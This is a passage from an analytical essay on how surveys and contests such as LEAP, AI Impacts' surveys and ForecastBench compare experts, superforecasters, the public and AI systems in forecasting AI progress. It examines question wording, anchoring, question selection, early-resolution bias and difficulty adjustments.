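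LEAP's four categories are too broad to test this, because a computer scientist who works on mathematical reasoning and one who works on earthquake warnings fall in the same category. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave significantly different forecasts in only 7.8% of comparisons between pairs of categories, not much more than the 5% expected by chance, but that result is weak evidence about specialists within each category.

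A better approach would be to ask panel members whether they work on the subject of each question, and to record their answers before anyone knows the outcome. If one expert in ten did for a typical question, a panel of 339 experts would include about 34 specialists. Analysts could then compare them with random groups of the same size, drawn from the other experts and from superforecasters, on the same questions.

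## Experiments on question wording and answer format

The wording of the questions can affect the result even if organisers recruit two groups fairly and both work equally hard. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' forecasts of when machines would outdo people differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. Organisers comparing two groups mainly need to find out whether a change of wording affects both alike.

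### Shared effects and unequal ones

Imagine that organisers ask experts and superforecasters how likely an AI advance is by 2030. A random half of each group answers with a percentage and the other half with odds, in the form "1 in X". These are invented medians, with the odds converted to percentages:

| | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds | Effect of asking for odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
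| Superforecasters | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points | None |

Asking for odds lowers both groups' forecasts equally, so the gap stays the same. But perhaps superforecasters are so used to converting between the two that they give 20% either way. The gap is then 10 points with percentages and zero with odds. This is an interaction between group and format:

Interaction = gap in one format − gap in the other

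An organiser who used only percentages would report that experts expect more progress, but one who used only odds would report that the groups agree.

Even an effect shared by both groups can change which group is more accurate. If 20% of such events happen, the superforecasters in the table are exactly right when they give percentages, and the experts are exactly right when they give odds. The more accurate group leads by 0.01 in Brier score each time, although the gap between the two groups' forecasts stays the same. So researchers measuring how much two groups disagree only need to check whether wording or format affects the groups differently, while those comparing accuracy also need to check whether it shifts both groups' forecasts.

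### Asking for a year or for a probability

The best randomised evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets the organisers give different versions to different people.

One of these experiments concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers get fixed-probability questions and estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed-year questions and estimate the chance by certain dates.

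Grace (2022) reported that, in 2022, researchers who named years gave a combined forecast of 29 years (roughly 2051), while those who named probabilities gave one of 46 years (roughly 2068). Grace added that the effect had also looked very robust in 2016. If organisers had asked experts for years and superforecasters for probabilities, they could have found a 17-year disagreement between two groups that believed the same thing.

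The format effect is also larger than a 13-year shift in forecasts that attracted much more attention. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) put the 50% date at 2047, compared with 2060 the year before. That shift is believable because the organisers kept their questions almost identical. If they had switched formats between surveys, nobody could have told how much of the shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from the new format.

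AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers before combining them, and a poorly chosen curve could create a difference between formats. But AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis, found that more flexible curves had little effect on the combined forecast, so the difference more likely comes from the answers themselves.

These experiments all took place within one group, so they can't reveal an interaction. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both formats with two groups, AI researchers and the public. Among other things, participants guessed how AI researchers would answer a question about when AI will have subjective experience:

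| Guesses about AI researchers' answers | Researchers guessing | Public guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by a fixed date, median | 50% | 50% |
| Probability by a fixed date, mean | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Year for a fixed probability, median | 2049.5 | 2035 |
| Year for a fixed probability, mean | 2074 | 2076 |

The groups' medians match in the first format and are about 15 years apart in the second. Their means are 4.4 points apart in the first format and only about a year apart in the second. Medians hide differences when many people pick a round number such as 50%, and a few people who name a very distant year can dominate a mean. An interaction may therefore come from how researchers combine forecasts as well as from the forecasters themselves.

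### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is arguably just a set of tasks, so one might expect similar dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report very different ones:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
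|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 survey followed the same pattern. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median answer was 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation and 200 years for a 90% chance.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and put its main finding in the title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The claim of "sooner" should be backed by two dates, one for tasks and one for occupations. Between 2022 and 2023, the task date moved by 13 years and the occupation date by 48, so a single date can badly misstate how much researchers have changed their minds.

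The two sets of questions differ in more than the one word that people often cite as the cause of this gap. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people forecast several particular ones, and thinking about a surgeon or a lorry driver may make full automation seem further off. Some may also have read "occupations" as including physical work, or as requiring that employers adopt the machines. The gap surprised Grace and colleagues, who don't claim to know its cause.

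The reanalysis suggests merging the two sets of answers into one forecast, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. That may suit a reader who wants one date, but a comparison between groups should keep the two sets separate, because experts may distinguish between a task and an occupation where the public doesn't.

Rewording doesn't always change answers this much. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. One had no deadline, one had a deadline of 100 years, and one covered only extinction through loss of control over AI. In 2023, the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. The three events aren't equally likely, so the answers were arguably too similar.

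### Percentages and odds

The XPT's organisers found a much larger effect when they asked the public about human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. According to AI Impacts, people given the other version first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

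The second version changed both the form of the answer and the examples. Odds may help people express very small probabilities, or people may have decided that extinction was less likely than death by lightning and picked a number well below that example, in this case one-fiftieth of it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right or which answer is closer to the truth.

AI Impacts doubts that the same problem explains why AI researchers give 5% for extinction. It argues that a researcher who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. It also argues that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI would be expected to notice such a large error, yet they give similar or slightly higher numbers. The second argument is stronger, because the first does not easily explain the answers from members of the public in the XPT,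 whose median was 5% in one format and practically zero in the other.

Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format than the public. Many experts had settled views on extinction before the tournament, and superforecasters have practice with small probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still matter, because the domain experts' 3% for extinction from AI was only about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. An effect one-tenth as large as the public's on a logarithmic scale would divide a forecast by almost four. The ratio between the groups would fall to two if this lowered only the experts' forecast, or rise to about 30 if it lowered only the superforecasters'.

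Under the log score, if the improbable event happens, a forecast of 5% gets a penalty of 3.0 and a forecast of 1 in 15 million gets 16.5. A group that answered in odds could therefore lose an entire tournament on one question because of its answer format.

### Anchoring on the figures shown

People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if it is a poor guide. Psychologists call this anchoring. Forecasting surveys encourage anchoring by giving everyone a baseline, usually for the good reason that it saves people from looking up the latest figure.

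LEAP's question gave a baseline of 2% for the share of work hours that involve generative AI, but a later figure was 4.1%. For 2030, the median expert forecast 18% and the median member of the public 10%. Murphy and colleagues describe the experts' forecast as about four times the current level, measured from 4.1%. But it was a ninefold increase from the 2% baseline the experts had seen.

How they would have answered with the better baseline depends on how they reached their forecasts:

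| | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual medians, after seeing 2% | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| The same increase in points, added to 4.1% | 20.1% | 12.1% | 8 points |
| The same multiple, applied to 4.1% | 36.9% | 20.5% | 16.4 points |

If people forecast in multiples of the baseline, an error in the baseline halved the gap between the groups, even though everyone saw the same number. The error would also have unequal effects if some economists on the panel already knew the research behind the baseline and ignored the 2%.

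Giving all groups the same baseline can make them look more alike than they are. In spring 2026, LEAP told respondents that AI could complete software tasks about 1.5 hours long with 80% reliability, and asked what that length would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But in the same survey, the groups' dates for reaching eight hours differed by up to nine years.

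These answers are not very consistent. If task length kept growing at the rate implied by each group's forecast for 2026, all three groups should have expected eight hours by about the end of 2027. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was only slightly later, but the public's was 2037. The baseline probably kept the public's first answer close to the other groups' answers, while the second question, which asked for a year, left more room for the public's general view of AI to affect its answer. It is also possible, but less likely, that the public expected a sudden slowdown. LEAP didn't randomise these questions, so this is only weak evidence of an interaction.

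### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies in between. The organisers asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

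Murphy and colleagues first reported the answers as probabilities. In November 2025 they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely mirror the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, simply gave a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) made three objections. The first was that the launch post had dropped the "best match" condition. Because the three scenarios had to cover every possible future, the rapid scenario could be the best match for a world that lacked most of what it described. One of the LEAP report's authors quickly agreed to restore the condition.

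The second objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to either 0% or 100%, so it's unclear what someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer.

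titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through the problem by separating three questions that are easy to confuse. Take someone who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also expect the panel to be fallible, with a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. For the third question, let these same two figures be the shares of panellists who choose it.

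| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule |

The 36% is the mean of the possible shares, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%. It is also the best answer to the third question if the organisers score by squared error, as LEAP does, because the mean minimises the expected penalty. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 20%.

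This also solves the volcano puzzle. Under squared error, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should write 51%, even though the share will never be 51%. The institute's original reading is correct for forecasters who know the scoring rule and expect the panel to be unanimous and right. But probably few people worked this out during the survey, especially since the question was three and a half pages long. According to titotal, the superforecaster David Mathers admitted misreading it.

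Because of this difference, the public could give a higher answer than superforecasters without being more optimistic about AI. The public's average answer for "rapid" was 26%, against 14% for superforecasters, but both groups could have thought that rapid progress had a 14% chance. The public's answer would come to 26% if it also thought that one panellist in seven would choose "rapid" when it hadn't happened. The gap could reflect different opinions of the panel, different readings of the question or different expectations about AI.

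By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and the launch post, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But it defended the question itself, partly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A vote gives the organisers a result they can use to score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still provide useful information if asked to predict his peers' votes.

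titotal accepted that some questions need to be scoreable, but replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects a well-informed panel and someone who thinks the panellists will answer like monkeys could both write 50%. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the panel's most likely choice, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if progress really were rapid. The organisers could score the last two. That would lengthen the survey a little, but it would be worth it for one of the few LEAP questions about AI progress as a whole. Karger's other reply, that the report's main findings don't depend on this question, is fair, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report stands.

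Another difficulty with using the votes to compare groups is that the panellists who made the forecasts will also help decide the outcome. Those who predicted "rapid" may be more likely to vote that it happened, so the experts might outscore the public because they were predicting their own votes.

Bouchard's third objection, about anchoring, is still unsettled. The slow scenario assumes considerable progress, and no scenario describes stagnation. Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Calling this scenario "slow" could make people treat large advances as the minimum. The LEAP author answered that "best match" already covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both replies are reasonable, but to rule out anchoring, the organisers would have to give a random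 half of the panel a version with a stagnation scenario.

### An early date that wasn't optimism

Good Judgment made a related complaint about reporting. It objected to calling superforecasters "bullish" for expecting AI to beat them on ForecastBench by 2028. It pointed out that the institute's blog post on the survey, published in February 2026, had left out the full report's doubts about what such a win would mean.

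Many superforecasters expected AI to win early because of how the benchmark works. The superforecasters' score comes from a single round in 2024, and many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where AI benefits from having more data. New AI systems can also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck.

Good Judgment's complaint is sound. A group can give an early date because it expects AI to improve quickly or because it thinks the test is easy. Organisers could distinguish these reasons by also asking when AI will beat superforecasters on new questions that both answer at the same time. Good Judgment does have an interest in playing down superforecasters' defeat, since it sells their forecasts. Its evidence is also mixed, as one superforecaster it quotes thought the last bit of improvement would be brutally hard for AI.

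### Randomising format within each group

To find out whether a gap between groups depends on the format, organisers should randomly assign formats within each group. They can measure the effect on forecasts as soon as the survey closes. Unlike in a test of accuracy, the estimate becomes more precise with more forecasters, even if no question has resolved.

The smaller group limits the precision. With 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, each split in half, and forecasts that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the interaction on one question is

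25 × √(1/169 + 1/170 + 1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 7 points

The interaction would have to be about 20 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Doubling the number of experts would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 superforecasters in each half. Averaging over 20 questions could reduce the detectable interaction to about 4 points, if the effect is similar across questions and the remaining noise is unrelated from one question to the next.

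Each person should answer in both formats over the course of the study, so that someone who is optimistic about everything affects the results for both formats equally. AI Impacts asks each person for only years or only probabilities throughout a survey, to avoid confusing them. A monthly panel such as LEAP could do the same within each survey, then switch each person to the other format the next month.

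To separate the effect of using odds from the effect of giving examples in the extinction experiment, organisers need four versions of the question, using percentages or odds, each with and without examples. To test baselines, they could show some people a single estimate and others the full range of estimates. They should also ask a few people from each group to think aloud while answering a draft, as AI Impacts does with its test respondents, because a question that is clear to a superforecaster may confuse an economist.

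Answers given as years are harder to compare with answers given as probabilities, but organisers can do it without fitting curves. They can calculate the share of people asked for years who put the 50% date before 2040, and the share of people asked for probabilities who give more than 50% by 2040. If the format makes no difference, the two shares should be about equal. Organisers can check this separately for experts and superforecasters.

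Once the questions resolve, organisers should report each group's score in each format. If experts beat superforecasters in both formats, the format is unlikely to explain their lead. If experts do best with percentages and superforecasters with odds, a decision maker should let each group use the format in which it does best.

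## Question sets: what gets asked and what has resolved so far

The choice of questions can determine which group of forecasters wins. Some questions also resolve years before others, so an early comparison can include only part of the set.

### How the mix of questions can decide the winner

Imagine a cautious group that gives every event a 10% chance and a bullish group that gives every event 40%. The organisers can ask about things that rarely change, such as whether a given country will ban a type of AI system, and 5% of those events happen. Or they can ask whether AI will reach certain scores on fast-moving benchmarks, and 60% of those events happen. These are the average Brier scores:

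| | Cautious group | Bullish group |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving questions | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Fast-moving questions | 0.49 | 0.28 |

In a set of 100 questions, the cautious group wins if 36 or fewer are about benchmarks, and otherwise the bullish group wins. Neither group has shown any ability to tell which events are more likely than others. Many of the XPT's resolved questions were of the slow kind, while contests on benchmark scores contain only the fast kind, so we should expect superforecasters to look better in the XPT even if their skill is the same in both.

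The Brier score also gives more weight to questions close to a toss-up. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on all the toss-ups, and averages 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the toss-ups instead of 0.25. This forecaster averages about 0.10 and wins, since lower scores are better.

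No mix of questions is neutral, but organisers can decide in advance how much each type should count and report the scores for each type separately. A reader who cares mostly about rare disasters can then ignore the scores on toss-ups.

### Outcomes that are easy to measure

Organisers need questions that somebody can resolve, so they tend to ask about things that already have published numbers, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and share prices. It is much harder to write a resolvable question about whether people have kept meaningful control over AI systems, or whether AI has made politics worse. Gil points out in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that how people specify a question can greatly affect how much they learn from the forecasts. Organisers may learn very little from a precise question about the wrong thing.

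Policymakers also want answers to conditional questions, such as whether serious accidents would become rarer if governments licensed large AI models. If no government does so, the question never resolves. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. So a ranking based on ordinary questions may not hold for the questions that matter most to a government.

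A good overall record can hide poor forecasts on important subjects. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts on four platforms and found that events happened about as often as the prices implied. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study found systematic over- and underestimates in some very important areas.

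### Who writes the questions

Users' interests determine which topics public forecasting sites cover. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has a disproportionate number of questions about cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. A contest that takes its questions from these sites will also lean towards the topics their users prefer.

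Some researchers instead use AI to generate questions from news articles after the fact. The news mostly reports things that happened, so these sets contain too few questions where nothing happened and the answer was "no". They also contain many questions that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one such set, Paleka and colleagues found that even a weak classifier could get more than 80% of the yes/no answers right by exploiting patterns in the questions.

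Who writes the questions can affect the result, even if neither group is trying to win. Experts who write questions about their own field may favour topics where they expect something to happen, since those topics interest them. Superforecasters may favour questions with good historical data, because they know how to use it.

Drawing questions at random from a large bank stops organisers from picking questions to suit one side. However, the sample represents only that bank, and nobody has a list of every question worth asking about AI to sample from. Organisers can instead sample from a narrower set that they can list in full, such as all the benchmarks a given research group tracked on a given day. Their conclusion then applies to those benchmarks and not to AI as a whole.

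When experts have little time, organisers might ask only the questions on which the groups disagree most, since a question on which they agree can't show which group forecasts better. This is a sensible use of the experts' time if the organisers measure the disagreement before the outcomes are known. But it tests who is right when the groups disagree rather than who forecasts better overall, and it can make a small overall difference look large.

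### The bias from early resolution

Suppose 100 questions ask whether various AI advances will happen within five years, and 40 of the advances will happen, eight in each year. One group gives every advance a 60% chance. The other gives every advance a 40% chance, which exactly matches the share that will happen. A question resolves "yes" as soon as its advance happens, but it can't resolve "no" until the five years are over.

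| | Resolved | Resolved "yes" | Brier score of the 60% group | Brier score of the 40% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two years | 16 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Just before the deadline | 40 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| After the deadline | 100 | 40 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The 60% group leads by a wide margin for five years, then falls behind when 60 questions resolve "no" at once. A larger set wouldn't have helped, because even with a thousand questions, every early resolution would be a "yes".

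The bias runs the other way if the organisers ask whether things will stay as they are. A question about whether a mathematical problem will remain unsolved until 2030 can resolve early only as "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so any answer known by 2025 had to be "no". In two datasets that researchers had used to test AI forecasters on past events, they found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one and 10% in the other had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer.

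Counting unresolved questions as "no" for the time being replaces one bias with another, because it favors groups that give low probabilities. After two years, the 40% group would score 0.192, and a group that gave every advance only 10% would beat it with 0.138. By the deadline, the 10% group would have the worst score of the three, at 0.33.

### Closing dates and interim deadlines

The simplest remedy is to score a question only once its planned closing date has passed, even if the answer is known earlier. In the example, the 16 early successes would not be scored until the fifth year. This removes the bias completely, but five-year questions then provide no results for five years. For tests on past events, Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been confirmed by now.

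Organisers who want results sooner can ask about interim deadlines from the start. Each group would forecast the chance of every advance by the end of each year. Suppose each group spreads its probability evenly over the five years, so the 60% group gives each advance a 24% chance of happening within two years and the 40% group gives it 16%. At the end of the second year, all 100 two-year questions resolve, 16 as "yes" and 84 as "no". The 40% group then leads with a Brier score of 0.134, against 0.141 for the 60% group (lower is better).

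That is the right winner, but the lead is 0.006 instead of the 0.04 it will reach by the end, so detecting it would take many more questions. Forecasts for successive deadlines on the same advance are also strongly related, so organisers shouldn't count them as separate evidence. The groups have to supply the interim forecasts themselves, because an analyst who divides a five-year forecast evenly afterwards will be unfair to a group that expected most of the advances in the final year.

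A third approach is to score unresolved questions against other people's forecasts until the answers are known. *ForecastBench* describes doing this for questions from forecasting sites, using the squared distance between a forecast and the site's latest crowd forecast. In the example, 24 of the 84 advances that remain after two years will still happen, so an accurate crowd would give each about 29%. If the organisers score the 16 resolved questions normally and the other 84 against that crowd, the 40% group leads by 0.04, the same as its final lead.

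This works well if the crowd is accurate. But if the crowd underestimates AI progress, as crowds often have, this favours whichever group makes the same mistake until the questions resolve. The interim deadlines are therefore safer for AI questions.

### Skipped questions and adjustments for difficulty

Forecasters also change the question set when they skip questions. Suppose everyone's Brier score is 0.05 on each of ten easy questions and 0.25 on each of ten hard ones. A group that answers all 20 averages 0.15. An equally good group that skips eight of the hard ones averages 0.083 and seems much better.

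*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) tested how much missing answers matter in simulations of AI benchmarks. When half the answers were missing at random, ranking systems by their simple averages still gave a correlation above 0.90 with the true ranking. The rankings failed severely when the missing answers were to questions of a particular difficulty. So why people skip questions matters more than how many they skip. An expert who skips questions outside their field is probably skipping the ones they find hardest.

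Subtracting the average Brier score on each question, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does for AI forecasters, would correctly give both groups zero here. But if only the best forecasters answer a question, the average score will be good and the question will look easier than it is. Analysts can address this by estimating skill and difficulty together:

Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's difficulty + chance

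This is a two-way fixed-effects model. It estimates a question's difficulty from forecasters' scores on that question and the same forecasters' scores on other questions. The adjusted score is the Brier score minus the estimated difficulty.

The model assumes that a better forecaster is better by the same amount on every question. Suppose instead that 10 questions are easy and 10 are hard, and that two equally skilled groups each beat the average by 0.01 on the easy questions and by 0.06 on the hard ones. The group that answers all 20 questions is ahead by 0.035 per question, while the group that skips eight hard ones is ahead by only 0.018. The first group looks almost twice as good because it answered more hard questions.

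If two groups share no questions, comparing them depends on a chain of other forecasters. Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.04 on questions from 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.05 on questions from 2026. That would put the new system ahead by 0.01. But the old model's knowledge has a cutoff date, so its forecasts tend to get worse over time. If they got worse by 0.02, that decline would be miscounted as harder questions, and the superforecasters would actually be ahead by 0.01.

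Adjusting for difficulty is much better than ignoring it, but not needing to adjust is better still. When organisers can't ask everyone every question, they should give each person a random selection and pay for complete answers, so that any remaining gaps are mostly random.

Analysts who report results for easy and hard questions separately should define "hard" by the forecasts, not the outcomes. *Evolving with Open Worlds* does this by measuring how uncertain the consensus was. If "hard" instead means that most people got the question wrong, whichever group disagreed with most people will appear to excel at hard questions.

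### How ForecastBench samples its questions

ForecastBench is the best example so far of a contest that samples from a large bank. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched it in 2024, the bank held 6,435 questions from nine sources. Four were forecasting sites (Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and one run by RAND), and the institute calls their questions "market questions". The other five supplied regularly updated data on armed conflict and protests (ACLED), temperatures (DBnomics), the US economy (FRED), share prices (Yahoo! Finance) and facts such as sports records and chess ratings (Wikipedia).

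Software uses these data to fill in templates for "dataset questions", such as whether the number of riots in the Philippines will be above its recent average, or whether an inflation rate will have risen by a certain date. Forecasters make a prediction for each of eight fixed dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. Nobody at the institute picks individual questions to suit a particular group, and the fixed dates avoid the bias from early resolution.

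Paleka and colleagues criticise the bank because 52% of its questions are about security and defence. Nearly all of those come from ACLED. However, ForecastBench draws equal numbers of questions from each source where it can, so ACLED supplies far less than half of a typical set. Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the dataset questions follow only a few templates, so a forecaster can do well by being good at a narrow kind of statistical prediction.

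Choosing to sample equally also gives the chess ratings and swimming records on Wikipedia about as much weight as all the conflicts in ACLED. The leaderboard weights the average scores on market and dataset questions equally. By August 2026, the superforecasters' score was based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

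For the first human comparison, in July 2024, the institute drew 200 questions and gave a random 20 to each of 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best AI model's 0.122. These results covered dataset questions up to 180 days ahead. Unresolved market questions were scored against the crowd forecast.

### The finding of likely parity

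AI systems then improved while the human forecasts stayed the same. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led the best model, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

It seems to have happened a little sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the difference. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

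The institute added that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot and were more consistent with parity than with a win for AI. So "likely parity" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, though it is not the result of an equivalence test.

### The superforecasters' 2024 forecasts

Within weeks, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new AI systems with a "frozen" human baseline from 2024. The superforecasters had answered none of the questions the new systems were answering.

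This is a strong objection, and the institute largely accepts it. In its July announcement, it warned that the comparison depended on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Bastani and colleagues had already pointed out that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they were ranked against each other only through other models.

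The institute has taken some care over that chain. It stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past the end of their training data, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed reanalysis of the benchmark. The institute also tested the adjustment in simulations, where adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

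For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Dominus found that the market is easier to beat on questions where its price is closer to 50%, which violates the adjustment's assumption. But the superforecasters' mix of questions happened not to favour them, and correcting for it would move their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

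Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters hadn't worked in teams. This is only partly right, because about halfway through the nine-day exercise they could see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions. They couldn't update their forecasts over the following months, as they would for a client. The exercise is a fair comparison of one-off forecasts from people and AI, but it doesn't show how well superforecasters do with their usual methods.

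A contest with fresh human forecasts gives similar results. Good Judgment said Metaculus's professionals had led the AI systems "by a large margin" in every contest. That lead had nearly vanished by spring 2026, but Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

### Market prices in the questions

The second objection is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from the day it created each question, usually ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment wrote that nobody had explored whether the top systems were doing something similar.

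Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by copying the price. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which turns Brier scores into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |
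| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown with the question | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows show the effect of giving models the market price. The institute's standard models improved by about 16 points with it, but they would have done better by submitting it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, and both were without that correction.

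Copying prices alone doesn't explain the parity at the top, because both leaders did better than either price. Cassi's system may still start from the price and improve on it, but the superforecasters could do that too, since they saw the prices on all 90 of their market questions and some mentioned them in their explanations. The shared prices probably make the two look more alike than they would if neither had seen them. The institute's separate Baseline leaderboard avoids this problem for AI models by withholding prices, but there is no equivalent for the superforecasters.

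Dominus also found that the published index can change even when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their adjusted score stayed the same. The institute converts adjusted scores to the index using the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, and that average had risen by more than a third.

### Short horizons and familiar topics

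Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes a third objection, that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that these are mostly short-run and mostly dataset questions. In July 2024, superforecasters made forecasts for eight fixed dates. Two years later, five of those dates had passed, the latest of which was one year after the forecasts. The other three fall in 2027, 2029 and 2034.

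AI systems can join the main leaderboard 50 days after their first forecasts, when only their 7-day and 30-day dataset questions have come due. A separate preliminary board ranks them after about ten days, using only their one-week forecasts. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026 but only one was in April, and called the March result noise. The institute replied in July that its analysis suggested the early rankings were robust, and by then 17 entries were above the superforecasters. The July count supports the institute on dataset questions over short periods, but it doesn't address the objection about longer periods.

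Good Judgment would also prefer questions that decision makers have proposed. It pointed out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, could just as well be dataset questions. According to Dominus's figures, half of the market questions also have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to forecast.

But a company that picks its own examples has the same problem. Good Judgment cited a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 as evidence that superforecasters still have an edge. The AI system matched the market, and Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten it. The Federal Reserve makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covers about 14 questions on one subject, and Good Judgment chose this example after superforecasters had already done well on it.

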